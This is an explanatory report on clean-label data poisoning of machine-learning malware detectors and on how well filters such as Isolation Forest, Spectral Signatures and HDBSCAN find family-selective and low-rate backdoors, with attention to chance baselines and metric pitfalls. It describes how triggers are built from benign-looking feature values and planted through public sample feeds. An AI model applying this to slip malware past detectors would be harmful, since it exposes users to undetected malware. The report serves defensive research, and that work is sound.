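# How well poisoning defenses detect family-selective and low-rate malware backdoors

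## What is a malware backdoor, and where can a defender look for it?

A malware detector is a program that checks whether a file is harmful. Many detectors now rely on machine learning. A security company collects many files already known to be malicious or benign and fits a statistical model, the classifier, to separate the two. A backdoor in such a detector is a learned association that makes the classifier label a file benign when it contains a particular pattern, the trigger. (Elsewhere in computer security, "backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a computer.) An attacker plants a backdoor by data poisoning, which means slipping chosen samples into the classifier's training data. The detector works about as well as before on files without the trigger, so it passes the accuracy tests that a company runs before release.

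Defenders have a fair number of methods for finding backdoors, most of them borrowed from image recognition. How often these methods succeed depends heavily on how much malware the attacker wants to protect and how many poisoned files they use.

### From a public feed to a trained detector

The detectors in this report are static, meaning they judge a file from its contents without running it, so a computer can block the file before it does harm. Software first converts each file into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers in which each position represents the same property for every file. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) introduced a widely used method for doing this with Windows programs. One of its example records describes a file of 33,334 bytes that imports 41 functions, has no digital signature and contains 170 readable strings. The record also gives the version numbers in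 the file's header and the count of each byte value. Because no list could have a position for every function and library name, a hash function assigns each name to one of a fixed number of bins. The vector had 2,351 entries in the first version of the method and has 2,568 in the latest.

The classifier that takes in these vectors is usually a set of boosted decision trees or a small neural network. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on single features, such as whether the file exceeds a certain size or has a signature, that ends in a score. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees, and most of this research uses the LightGBM software library to do it. A neural network passes the vector through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a simple nonlinear function. Severi, Meyer and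 colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, trained both on the same 600,000 Windows files. The trees missed 1.7% of malware and wrongly flagged 1.1% of benign files; a four-layer network missed 1.1% and wrongly flagged 0.7%. The two perform similarly at ordinary detection, but the choice matters more for defense because several methods use a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes, which trees don't have.

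Training files also have to be labelled malicious or benign, and nobody can inspect millions of them by hand. The labels usually come from VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products on any file a user uploads. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) describe this labelling in unusual detail in *EMBER2024*. For 64 weeks they selected files on the day they were first submitted, and they waited at least 30 days for a later scan before trusting a benign verdict. They counted a file as malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it and as benign if none did, and they discarded the rest. The delay matters because every product initially missed 6,315 of the malicious files in their collection.

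A detector built this way gets worse over time, because malware authors keep writing new programs and a classifier handles variants of its training data much better than unfamiliar malware. Joyce and colleagues tested their LightGBM model on 75 malware families absent from its training data, and its precision-recall score (1 is perfect) was 0.90, against more than 0.99 on the full test set. Some of that gap comes from the make-up of the test, which had 2,709 malicious files among 303,000 benign ones, but they interpret it as a real loss of performance. Companies therefore retrain regularly on fresh files. Severi and colleagues say this takes tens to hundreds of millions of samples, and that harmless software is the hard part to cover because it is so plentiful and varied. Public feeds supply enough files, but anyone can upload to them, and Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger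 Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, still describe retraining on such feeds as an open attack surface.

### Poison with honest labels

An outsider who uploads a file controls its contents but not its label, which antivirus products assign. This is only a small obstacle to poisoning.

In an invented example, an attacker writes a calendar program that only shows dates. Its header gives the version number 83, the file is exactly 912 kilobytes long, and it contains 19 strings in the form of web addresses. None of these values affects what the program does. Every antivirus product passes the file, and the feed correctly records it as benign. Several hundred other harmless programs then reach the feed with the same three values. Because this combination always appears with the label "benign" in the training data, training makes it count towards a benign score. Months later, the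 attacker releases a password stealer with the same three values. The detector would otherwise have caught it, but these values may shift its score to benign.

This is clean-label poisoning. Every label in the training set is true, so a defender who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. Utomo and colleagues define a trigger as a set of pairs {(f₁, v₁), …, (fₖ, vₖ)}, where each f is a feature and each v is the value assigned to it. Applying the trigger to a file overwrites those k entries of its vector. The attacker wants G(x) = F(x) for every file without the trigger, where x is the file's vector, F is a classifier trained on clean data, and G is the same classifier trained on poisoned data. For malware that F would have caught, the attacker wants G(x′) = benign, where x′ is the file's vector with the trigger in it.

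Severi and colleagues explain the effect in terms of density. The poisoned files form a dense cluster in the space of possible vectors, and the classifier's boundary shifts to include it. A cluster in an otherwise empty region has the most influence, because no ordinary files there counteract it, but it is also the most conspicuous.

Real programs limit what a trigger can contain. Hashes are hard to reverse, and many of the remaining features depend on one another, so Severi and colleagues could independently set only 17 of the 2,351 feature-vector entries in a Windows program. Within that limit, they tried to modify 100 benign programs for each of two classifiers, then ran the modified programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine for observing suspicious software. Every benign program that they successfully modified kept its benign label.

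### Broad, narrow and small

Severi and colleagues built what may be called a broad backdoor, meant to make any malware with the trigger pass as benign. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that malware authors have little reason to protect anybody's work but their own. Its attack targets a single malware family, a group of variants that usually share code or an author. This family-selective backdoor should activate only when the trigger is combined with traits that the chosen family's files already share. Other malware with the trigger should still be classified as malicious. The attacker gives up nothing of value, and the backdoor becomes harder to detect, because a test that puts the right trigger on a random piece of malware may show nothing unusual.

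An attacker has many malware families to choose from, and most are small. Joyce and colleagues count 6,787 in their data. Twelve of these make up 34% of the malicious files, while 3,124 have five files or fewer. The detector outputs only "malicious" or "benign". The family names come from separate tools that reconcile the names used by different antivirus products.

A low-rate backdoor is one that the attacker plants with well under 1% of the training set. Low rate and selectivity are separate properties, though they are easily confused because both make an attack less visible. A broad backdoor can be low-rate. Severi and colleagues poisoned 0.25% of the whole training set, and their best trigger got more than half of the malware past LightGBM when they allowed changes to any feature. An attacker could also poison 2% of the training set to protect a single family. Yang and colleagues combined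 the two properties, protecting one family and poisoning 0.1% of the whole set by default. If a defense fails against their attack, the cause may be the narrow target, the small number of poisoned files or both, and only an experiment that changes one while holding the other fixed can separate them.

### Four places to look

A defender can first look for a backdoor in the training data, before training the model. A whole-set filter scores all the training files, or all those of one class, and removes the suspicious ones, but it can also remove clean files by mistake. Severi and colleagues tried filters based on outliers, on dense clusters and on a shared direction in the data. These filters need the poisoned training set. The defender in their threat model also had a small trusted set of labelled files and knew that the attacker would target the most influential features. That is a generous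 assumption, and it let them run the filters on 32 features instead of 2,351. Activation Clustering, a filter from image recognition, also needs a trained neural network, because it compares the activations that different training files produce in the last hidden layer.

After training, a defender can examine the classifier itself. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that would push every input into one class, and treats that change as a candidate trigger. The search requires access to the model's internals and some clean samples. With MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), the defender trains many "shadow" classifiers, some clean and some with random backdoors, then trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart by their responses to a set of queries. Yang and colleagues trained 2,304 shadow models of each kind with 2% of the clean training data. MNTD produces one score for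 the whole model, which is enough to hold back a release but does not identify the files responsible.

Other methods look for triggers in incoming files. A defender using STRIP mixes each incoming file's vector with those of many clean files and classifies the mixtures. A trigger should dominate the mixtures so that nearly all of them get the same label, so the defender flags files whose predictions are unusually uniform. Yang and colleagues used 100 mixtures per file, which adds 100 classifications for every file a customer opens. STRIP requires the working classifier and a stock of clean files. It gives a verdict on one file at a time and does not remove the backdoor from the classifier.

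A defender can also repair a model after training, which need not involve detecting anything. Fine-pruning, for instance, removes the units of a neural network that seem to carry the backdoor and then retrains the network a little. The defender must be able to change the model and must have clean data for the retraining. Because the repair produces a new classifier and no list of files to check against the truth, evaluators measure how far the attack success rate falls and how much ordinary accuracy is lost. This pruning is specific to neural networks, so the owner of a LightGBM detector would more naturally clean the data and train again.

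Nearly all of these approaches assume that the defender has clean reference data. Severi and colleagues consider this reasonable because security companies often keep internal, vetted files. The assumption is less safe when the reference set comes from the same public feed as the training set, because both may then contain poison.

### The data behind the numbers

Nearly all the published detection rates come from a handful of collections:

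- EMBER 2018 holds features from 1 million Windows programs. Elastic, the security company that hosts it, warns that its files are deliberately harder to classify than those of the 2017 release, which is the one that Severi and colleagues used.
- EMBER2024, from Joyce and colleagues, covers 3.2 million files in six formats, collected between September 2023 and December 2024. Utomo and colleagues use only its 64-bit Windows programs.
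- Drebin offers 5,560 malicious Android apps from 179 families, all collected between August 2010 and October 2012. Researchers commonly pair them with 123,453 benign apps.
- AndroZoo is a growing archive of more than 27 million Android apps. Yang and colleagues drew 149,534 of them, from 2015 and 2016, with 400 malware families.
- BODMAS is a set of Windows malware and benign programs with family labels, which experiments on family-selective backdoors require.
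- Contagio, in the version that Severi and colleagues used, consists of 10,000 PDF files, half of them malicious.

The proportion of benign files in these sets affects what a poisoning rate means. In the clean-label attacks described here, only benign files carry poison, so the rate can refer to a share of the whole training set or of the benign class. The rate within the benign class is the overall rate divided by the benign share of the set. Severi and colleagues poisoned 6,000 of 600,000 files, or 1%. Half of the 600,000 were benign, so the poisoned files made up 2% of the benign class, and a filter that examines only benign files faces twice the overall rate. Yang and colleagues used data that were 90% benign, so 0.1% of the whole set becomes only 0.11% of the benign class, which is about 100 files either way.

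Some papers report a poison rate without stating what it is a percentage of. Utomo and colleagues trained on 120,000 files from EMBER 2018, half of them benign, at "a 1% poison rate". That could mean 1,200 poisoned files, if the rate is a share of the whole training set, or 600, if it is a share of the benign files.

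## What does a reported detection rate measure, and what would chance give?

A detection rate is ambiguous unless its denominator is stated. "Detects 90%" could mean 90% of the poisoned files, 90% of the files a defender flagged, or 90% of backdoored classifiers. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defenses, most tested on images. They found no standard set of measures and inconsistent names for the common ones.

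### Counting what a filter removes

Suppose a whole-set filter scores P poisoned samples and C clean ones, and removes p of the poisoned and c of the clean. Three measures can be computed from these counts. The last column of the table gives each measure's expected value if the same number of samples were removed at random.

| Measure | Formula | Expected from random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Poison recall | p / P | (p + c) / (P + C) |
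| Clean removal rate | c / C | (p + c) / (P + C) |
| Precision | p / (p + c) | P / (P + C) |

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for collections of captioned images and reports the first two measures as "Poison Recall" and "Clean FPR" (false positive rate). "False positive rate" has a different meaning in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024), a paper on malware and network traffic. There it is the share of harmless test samples that the finished classifier wrongly flags, so it measures the classifier rather than the filter. Instead of recall, the same paper reports the share of poison that the filter misses, 1 − p/P.

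None of these counts shows whether the attack still works. For that, the defender retrains the classifier on the remaining data and measures the attack success rate:

ASR(G) = (number of files in D for which G(x′) = benign) / (number of files in D)

D is the set of malicious test files that a clean classifier F detects, G is the classifier under test, and x′ is again the vector with the trigger. "Before filtering" means G was trained on the whole poisoned set, and "after filtering" means it was trained on the data the filter kept. Severi and colleagues report the complement, accuracy on triggered malware, so a low number in their results means a strong attack.

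A single before-and-after comparison of a defense is weak evidence, because training is partly random. Abad and colleagues ran one image experiment ten times for each defense, with 0.5% of the whole training set poisoned. Accuracy on clean images varied little across runs for most defenses, but attack success varied widely for more than half.

### What random removal catches

If a random share q of a class is discarded, each poisoned sample in that class has probability q of being removed, so the expected recall is q. A filter that discards 15% of the benign class would therefore get 15% recall by chance. One filter that Severi and colleagues set to discard 15% removed 962 of 6,000 poisoned files, or 16%, barely more than expected by chance.

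The same recall is further above chance when a defense flags fewer samples. Utomo and colleagues set an outlier detector to flag 2% of the samples. They don't report how many benign files it removed, so the best estimate of chance recall is that same 2%. On EMBER 2018, when they hid the poison in benign files that resemble malware, recall against three of their triggers was between 0.00% and 1.13%. These results are below chance, meaning the detector ranked the poisoned files as more ordinary than typical clean ones. Recall against another trigger was 6.33%, which is still poor but about three times the chance level.

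A fixed removal budget also limits even a perfect ranking. If 20% of the data is poisoned, a filter that removes 5% can catch at most a quarter of the poison. Li and colleagues tested this case on one image-text attack, and the attack's success rate was 97.60% after a fixed 5% removal but 4.00% when their method chose how much to remove. When very little of the data is poisoned, a fixed budget limits precision instead. A filter that discards 45,000 benign files to find 6,000 poisoned ones cannot have a precision above 13%, or above 0.2% if only 100 are poisoned.

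Recall is also noisy when few files are poisoned. Randomly removing 15% of files catches 15 of 100 poisoned files on average, but roughly 95% of random draws catch between 8 and 22. A recall of 20% on 100 poisoned files is therefore compatible with random removal, but on 6,000 it would be far above what chance would plausibly produce.

Researchers can measure the chance level as well as calculate it. Li and colleagues removed as many samples at random as their filter had removed, then trained a model on the rest. For one attack, the success rate stayed above 87% after random removal but was 4.20% after filtering. As a second control, they used an "oracle" that removes all the poison using the true labels. Comparing a filter with both controls shows how much of the available improvement it achieved.

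The mix of clean and poisoned samples that goes into the filter also needs checking. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), a paper on backdoors in spiking neural networks, caps the clean samples in its test pool at 3,000 but keeps every poisoned one. In one experiment the attack has a poisoning rate of 10%, but the pool contains 592 poisoned samples and 3,000 clean ones, so 16.5% of it is poisoned. The paper states this and computes its detection rates on the pool. Recall and clean removal rate can stay the same when the mix changes, at least for a filter with a fixed cut-off, but precision changes because it depends directly on the share of poisoned samples.

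### The same filter against 1,000 and 100 poisoned files

That dependence matters a lot at low poisoning rates. For example, an attacker might add either 1,000 or 100 poisoned benign apps to a training set of 90,000 clean benign apps and 10,000 malicious ones, which is about the size of the Android set that Yang and colleagues used. The poisoned apps would make up about 1% or 0.1% of the whole set. A filter then scores every app labeled benign, with an assumed recall of 90% and a clean removal rate of 2% in both cases.

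| | 1,000 poisoned | 100 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned apps removed | 900 | 90 |
| Clean apps removed | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Precision | 33% | 4.8% |
| Recall expected from random removal | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Poisoned apps left | 100 | 10 |

Neither headline rate has changed, but precision has fallen by a factor of seven. Precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)), where r is the recall, f the clean removal rate and π the poisoned share of the samples that the filter scores. To get back to 33% precision against 100 poisoned apps, the filter would need a clean removal rate of 0.2% instead of 2%. The filter's ranking is no worse, since recall is 30 times the chance level in the first case and 43 times in the second.

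One in three flagged apps carries the trigger when there are 1,000 poisoned apps, compared with one in 21 when there are 100. Assuming an analyst spends 15 minutes on each flagged app, finding one poisoned app takes an average of 45 minutes in the first case and more than five hours in the second. Checking every flagged app would take 675 hours in the first case and about 470 hours in the second.

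The analyst may also miss the attack, which could be worse than losing the hours. A poisoned app is a harmless program with a few odd values, and so are many of the 1,800 clean apps that the filter flagged. The repetition of those values reveals the attack, so an analyst needs at least two poisoned apps to compare. In the first case, a random sample of 20 flagged apps will almost certainly contain two or more. In the second, about three samples out of four contain one or none, and the analyst might reasonably conclude that the filter was reacting to unusual software.

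Precision matters less if the company deletes flagged files without review. The direct loss is then 1,800 clean apps in both cases. The company would also lose roughly that many whenever nobody has attacked it, which is presumably most of the time. When Li and colleagues ran their filter on collections without any poison, it still removed 5–10% of the data from single sources and 20% of a mixed-source set. Most of the defense papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed don't discuss what happens when there is no backdoor.

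### Rankings without a cut-off

Recall and precision both depend on where the defender draws the line between keeping and removing. AUC avoids that choice. Pair every poisoned item with every clean item:

AUC = (pairs in which the poisoned item scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / (all pairs)

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 at any poisoning rate, which makes AUC convenient for comparing experiments. But when few apps are poisoned, a filter can have a high AUC and still miss all of them. For example, if 2,700 of the 90,000 clean apps score above every poisoned app and the other clean apps score below, the AUC is 0.97, yet a defender who removes the 1,800 highest-scoring apps removes only clean ones.

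Recall at a stated clean removal rate is therefore a more useful measure of a filter. Li and colleagues report it for a common quality score of how well a caption matches its image. With the cut-off set to remove 5% of clean samples, filtering by this score caught at most 13% of the poison in any of five attacks. Random removal at the same rate would have caught about 5%.

### Why the results don't fit in one table

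AUC can also measure how well a defense distinguishes backdoored classifiers from clean ones. Yang and colleagues tested MNTD on 128 clean classifiers and 128 that carried the stealthiest broad backdoor from Severi and colleagues. The average AUC was 0.919, or 0.800 without a step that tunes the queries. An AUC of 0.919 means that MNTD ranked the backdoored classifier as more suspicious in about 92% of pairs of one backdoored and one clean classifier. This is not comparable to a filter's recall of 92%, because it compares models instead of files, and because random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 but might give a filter a recall of only 2%.

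In that test, too, half of the classifiers had backdoors. A company that expects one backdoored model in a hundred would have the same precision problem. If a test caught 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones (invented figures), only about 7% of the flagged models would have backdoors.

Repair methods add a third kind of result. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one called Anti-Backdoor Learning on two neural networks that read a file's raw bytes. The defender sets aside the training samples that a network learns suspiciously easily, makes the network unlearn them, and then trains it further on clean data. The attackers had poisoned 320 files, 1% of the training set. The method also set aside 1% of the training set, and a random selection of that size would have included about three poisoned files.

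On one of the networks, the method found 8 of the 320 poisoned files, a recall of 2.5%. Attack success still fell from 21.93% to 0%, but accuracy on clean files fell from 99.00% to 50.00%, which is no better than guessing on a test set split evenly between malicious and benign files. A network that calls every file malicious would produce exactly these two results, and it would rank as a perfect defense in a table sorted by attack success. On the other network, the method found none of the poisoned files. Attack success rose from 95.43% to 99.85% and accuracy fell to 55.95%, which would fit a network that calls nearly everything benign. The final attack success rate is therefore weak evidence about the backdoor in both cases.

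Abad and colleagues saw similar damage in image classifiers, where two defenses suppressed a difficult clean-label attack only by reducing clean accuracy below 10%. Their survey also found that more papers report attack success than clean accuracy. At security conferences, about 80% report attack success and 39% report clean accuracy. At AI conferences, the figures are 65% and 48%.

Researchers can compare a filter and a repair method fairly if they test both on the same attack and data, use each to produce a finished classifier, and report attack success together with clean accuracy. A model-level test like MNTD doesn't belong in that comparison because it doesn't produce a new malware classifier.

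### The poison that survives

The number of poisoned samples left after filtering is P − p, which can be enough to sustain an attack even when recall is high. Li and colleagues report that their filter removed 91% of the poison and 4% of the clean data against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, yet attack success rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control, they removed only the detected poison and kept all the clean data. With the missed 9% still in the training set, attack success was 78.98%, compared with 1.55% when they removed every poisoned sample.

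The gap between 94.0% and 78.98% may mean that losing clean data helped the attacker, which would fit Severi and colleagues' density explanation. But the two figures come from different training runs, so the gap could also be noise.

The results of Severi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well a malware backdoor survives partial filtering. Their best unrestricted trigger got more than half of the malware past LightGBM with 1,500 poisoned files, and more than 97% with 6,000. A filter with 75% recall would remove 4,500 of the 6,000 files, and the remaining 1,500 would still let the attacker get most malware through. This assumes that the remaining files work as well as a fresh set of 1,500. They may not, because a filter tends to remove the most conspicuous samples, which can be the ones with the strongest effect.

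Comparing recall across poisoning rates is also misleading, because recall doesn't show how many poisoned files remain in the training set. A filter with 90% recall on 6,000 poisoned files leaves 600, while one with 50% recall on 600 leaves 300, half as many. A paper that reports only a percentage should at least state the number of poisoned files, P, so that readers can calculate how many remain.

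### Triggers that work without poisoning

Attack success is also a flawed measure of backdoors, because a trigger may fool even a classifier trained without any poisoned samples. Attackers often build triggers from values that a classifier already associates with harmless software. One strategy of Severi and colleagues picks the features and values that push a clean model's score most strongly towards benign. If adding these values to malware fools a clean model, that is evasion, an attack on the finished model, and removing samples from the training set won't reliably stop it.

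A hypothetical test with 1,000 malicious files shows how the two effects mix. A clean classifier detects 900 of the files, but misses 200 of those 900 once the trigger is added. The poisoned classifier misses 700 triggered files: the 100 that the clean one never detected, the 200 that the trigger alone hides, and 400 more. Counting over all malware, as Xin and colleagues do, gives an attack success rate of 70%. Counting only the 900 files that the clean classifier detected without the trigger, as Yang and colleagues do, gives 600 out of 900, or 67%. They exclude the other 100 because malware that already passes as benign does not need a backdoor.

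The condition removes the 100 files that would have passed anyway, but not the 200 that the trigger hides from a clean classifier. Poisoning accounts for only 400 of the 900, or 44%. To separate the effect of poisoning from that of the trigger alone, a tester can either run the triggered malware through the clean classifier as well and report ASR(G) − ASR(F), or count only the 700 triggered files that the clean classifier detects. The poisoned classifier misses 57% of those 700.

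Published definitions can be unclear on this point. In their success rates, Utomo and colleagues count "triggered malware samples that are detected by the clean model" but misclassified by the backdoored one. Taken literally, this means that the clean model is tested on the file with its trigger, which would be the stricter condition. But the phrase could also mean malware that the clean model detects before the trigger is added, in which case the success rates still include some files that would evade the clean model too once they carry the trigger.

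In the invented test, attack success would stay at about 22% even if a filter removed every poisoned sample, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the filter had missed some. Training without any of the poison gives this baseline rate. Li and colleagues measured a baseline of 1.55% for ToxicTextCLIP, so nearly all of that attack's success came from the poisoned data. The filter caught all the poison from another attack they tested (100% recall), but that attack had succeeded only 0.02% of the time before any filtering.

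## How well do outlier filters catch a broad backdoor at a 1% poisoning rate?

How well an outlier filter catches the backdoor depends heavily on the values in the trigger. In experiments by Severi and colleagues, a simple outlier filter removed all 6,000 poisoned files when the trigger combined values that almost never occur together in real programs, but it did about as well as random removal when the trigger's values occurred together in real benign programs.

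Those experiments used Windows files from 2017 and earlier. Utomo and colleagues found the same pattern on the newer EMBER 2018 and EMBER2024 datasets, where the same filter's recall was about 100% for the first kind of trigger and 0–3% for the second.

### Three triggers

Severi and colleagues choose their triggers using SHAP values, which divide a classifier's score for a file among the file's features. A positive value means the feature pushes the score towards "malicious", a negative value means it pushes towards "benign", and a value near zero means it has little effect either way.

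Two of the paper's triggers choose each feature's value independently. The rare-value trigger (MinPopulation in the paper) uses the values that occur least often in the data. The neutral-value trigger (CountAbsSHAP) uses fairly common values that carry little evidence that a file is malicious or benign. Both use only values found in real benign files, but some of those values are bizarre. For example, one trigger from the sandbox tests sets the required Windows version to 38078.

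Feature values that are ordinary on their own can be unusual in combination. For example, a program might plausibly come from a 1990s compiler or have a 2017 creation date, but few programs have both. When values were chosen independently, it took only three or four features to produce a combination that no real file in the training data had.

The Combined trigger uses values that benign files have in common. Even versions with up to 32 features matched hundreds or thousands of real benign files.

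In the filter tests, all three triggers drew on the same 17 modifiable features, so they differed mainly in the values they gave those features. Before any filtering, LightGBM detected 59.35% of malware with the rare-value trigger and 55.80% with the neutral-value trigger, but 83.20% with the Combined trigger. The neural network detected 40.99% with the rare-value trigger and 84.57% with the Combined trigger.

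The Combined trigger was by far the weakest of the three on LightGBM, apparently because the attacker was limited to changing 17 features. When the attacker could change any features, a 16-feature Combined trigger got more than 99.9% of malware past LightGBM at the same poisoning rate. Severi and colleagues report no filter results for that stronger version.

### Isolation Forest

Isolation Forest flags files that are easy to separate from the rest. It draws a small random sample of files, picks a feature at random, and splits the sample at a random point between that feature's lowest and highest values. It splits each part again in the same way until every file is alone. A file with an extreme value takes few splits to isolate, while a file surrounded by similar ones takes many. The method repeats this over many trees, averages the number of splits h for each file, and converts it to a score:

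s = 2^(−h / c)

Here c is the expected number of splits for a sample of that size. A file that takes c splits scores 0.5, and scores near 1 indicate an anomaly.

Severi and colleagues used default settings but didn't name their software. In scikit-learn, a widely used library, the default is 100 trees built on 256 samples each, which makes c about 10.2. With that value, a file isolated after four splits scores 0.76. The library's automatic setting flags every file that scores above 0.5, so the defender doesn't choose in advance how many files to remove.

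This method suits poison that is rare and unlike everything else. It can isolate even six thousand files with the same odd values, because a sample of 256 contains only about five of them. One or two splits can cut those five off from the other files, and a few more separate them from each other.

### Spectral Signatures

Spectral Signatures is a search for a group of samples that are all shifted in the same direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, designed it for image classifiers. The defender trains a network on the poisoned data and records each image's representation R(x), the list of values in one of the network's later layers. For each class, the defender computes the average representation R̄ and finds the direction v in which the representations vary most. Each image then gets the score

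τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

which is its squared distance from the average along that direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and retrains the network.

This works only if v points roughly from the clean samples towards the poisoned ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the distance between the clean and poisoned averages, and σ² an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. The separation between the groups adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line joining their averages. If that amount is small compared with σ², v will probably follow some ordinary difference among clean samples.

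Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups almost completely if

Δ² ≥ 6σ² / ε

To meet this condition, the averages must be about 8σ apart at a poisoned share of 10% and about 17σ apart at 2%, the share of the benign class that Severi and colleagues poisoned. The filter can still succeed at smaller distances, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and Tran and colleagues did not try to tighten its constants.

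The filter did work on their images. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to a class of 5,000, and in most tests the filter left few or none of them. In the worst of their main results it left 57 of 250, a recall of 77%, whereas random removal would have caught about 7%. The filter still worked when they made the class more varied by merging cats and dogs into "pets".

The filter failed on raw pixels because the trigger's signal was too weak there. A network that has learned the backdoor amplifies that signal in its later layers. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) similarly explains that as a model learns to link the trigger with a label, the representations of poisoned samples line up with one another.

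Because LightGBM has no such layers, Severi and colleagues computed the scores directly from 32 features of the benign files. They did the same when defending the neural network. Scoring the features directly is closer to the raw-pixel test that failed than to the version that worked. They then removed the 15% of files with the highest scores.

### HDBSCAN with silhouette scores

HDBSCAN finds dense groups of files, so it suits poison that forms a tight cluster. As the documentation for the hdbscan library explains, the algorithm first measures how crowded each file's surroundings are. The core distance of a file x, written core(x), is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor. The algorithm then replaces the ordinary distance d(x, y) between two files with

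max{core(x), core(y), d(x, y)}

which leaves files in dense regions where they are and pushes files in sparse regions further from everything else.

Next, the algorithm links all the files into a single tree and removes the links one at a time, longest first. When a removal splits a cluster, the algorithm counts the two pieces as new clusters only if both reach a minimum size. It treats any smaller piece as files dropping out of the cluster. The algorithm keeps the clusters that last longest during this process and labels the remaining files as noise.

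Severi and colleagues set the minimum cluster size at 3,000 files, so 6,000 poisoned files were enough to form a cluster of their own. They then calculated silhouette scores:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For each file, a is the average distance to the other files in its cluster, and b is the average distance to the files in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the file belongs to a tight, well-separated group. The defender removes files from each cluster at random, with a probability related to the cluster's score, so even a cluster made up entirely of poison may lose only some of its files.

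### What the filters removed

The tables give the results from Severi and colleagues. The percentages are calculated for 300,000 clean benign files and 6,000 poisoned ones. The poisoned files make up 1% of the whole training set. "Accuracy afterwards" is the share of triggered malware that the classifier detects after retraining on the filtered data.

**LightGBM**

| Trigger | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Clean files removed | Chance recall | Accuracy afterwards |
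|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-value | Isolation Forest | 6,000 (100%) | 11,184 (3.7%) | 5.6% | 99.17% |
| Rare-value | Spectral Signatures | 962 (16.0%) | 45,000 (15.0%) | 15.0% | 71.19% |
| Rare-value | HDBSCAN | 3,825 (63.8%) | 102,251 (34.1%) | 34.7% | 74.22% |
| Neutral-value | Isolation Forest | 6,000 (100%) | 11,480 (3.8%) | 5.7% | 99.21% |
| Neutral-value | Spectral Signatures | 961 (16.0%) | 44,999 (15.0%) | 15.0% | 66.77% |
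| Neutral-value | HDBSCAN | 3,372 (56.2%) | 93,430 (31.1%) | 31.6% | 70.55% |
| Combined | Isolation Forest | 204 (3.4%) | 8,927 (3.0%) | 3.0% | 83.68% |
| Combined | Spectral Signatures | 328 (5.5%) | 45,000 (15.0%) | 14.8% | 79.31% |
| Combined | HDBSCAN | 1,607 (26.8%) | 115,282 (38.4%) | 38.2% | 84.27% |

**Neural network**

| Trigger | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Clean files removed | Chance recall | Accuracy afterwards |
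|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-value | Isolation Forest | 6,000 (100%) | 14,512 (4.8%) | 6.7% | 99.99% |
| Rare-value | Spectral Signatures | 906 (15.1%) | 45,000 (15.0%) | 15.0% | 64.08% |
| Rare-value | HDBSCAN | 3,075 (51.3%) | 137,597 (45.9%) | 46.0% | 35.08% |
| Neutral-value | Isolation Forest | 6,000 (100%) | 15,362 (5.1%) | 7.0% | 99.99% |
| Neutral-value | Spectral Signatures | 906 (15.1%) | 45,000 (15.0%) | 15.0% | 86.31% |
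| Neutral-value | HDBSCAN | 2,499 (41.7%) | 125,460 (41.8%) | 41.8% | 58.54% |
| Combined | Isolation Forest | 175 (2.9%) | 13,289 (4.4%) | 4.4% | 80.30% |
| Combined | Spectral Signatures | 904 (15.1%) | 45,000 (15.0%) | 15.0% | 96.89% |
| Combined | HDBSCAN | 1,610 (26.8%) | 120,401 (40.1%) | 39.9% | 89.50% |

Isolation Forest is the only one of the three filters that completely removes an attack. Against the rare-value and neutral-value triggers, it found every poisoned file and discarded roughly 4–5% of the clean ones. The retrained classifiers then detected nearly all the triggered malware, which shows that those two triggers do very little without poisoning. Against the Combined trigger, Isolation Forest found 204 poisoned files in one case, when random removal would have found about 179, and 175 in the other, when random removal would have found about 264.

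The paper's "goodware removed" column may include poisoned files, in which case the filters removed fewer clean files than the table suggests. Spectral Signatures always removes 15% of a class, so it should remove fewer clean files when it removes more poisoned ones, yet the clean count is 45,000 or 44,999 in all six of its rows. If the column does include poisoned files, Isolation Forest removed about 2–3% of clean files against the two independent triggers. The other rates would barely change.

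Spectral Signatures performs close to chance in five of six rows and well below chance in the other, even though it can remove more than seven times as many samples as were poisoned. One reason is probably the lack of a learned representation.

Feature scaling may be part of the problem. The 17 modifiable features include a timestamp in seconds and a file size in bytes, and their large values would dominate the variance unless the defender rescaled them. Severi and colleagues don't mention rescaling. Utomo and colleagues standardized their features and caught 59–98% of the poison from the same two kinds of independent trigger while removing only 2% of the samples.

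HDBSCAN's recall against the independent triggers on LightGBM was nearly twice what chance would give. On the neural network, its advantage was small for the rare-value trigger and absent for the neutral-value one. It also discarded 31–46% of the clean benign files, which few companies would accept. It probably did so because harmless programs also form many tight clusters, such as successive versions of one product. Severi and colleagues describe this clustering as a basic difficulty for defenders.

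### Why the Combined trigger hides

A poisoned file with the Combined trigger lies close to real files that have the same values. Isolation Forest needs many splits to separate it from them, and so gives it an ordinary score. HDBSCAN tends to cluster it with legitimate software. The file may also not stand out along the direction of greatest variance, which would explain why Spectral Signatures caught only 5.5% of this poison on LightGBM while discarding 15% of the clean files.

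A filter with below-chance recall makes the training set slightly worse, because it removes a larger share of the clean files than of the poisoned ones. HDBSCAN removed 38% of the clean files but only 27% of the Combined poison on LightGBM, so the poisoned share of the benign class rose from 2.0% to 2.3%.

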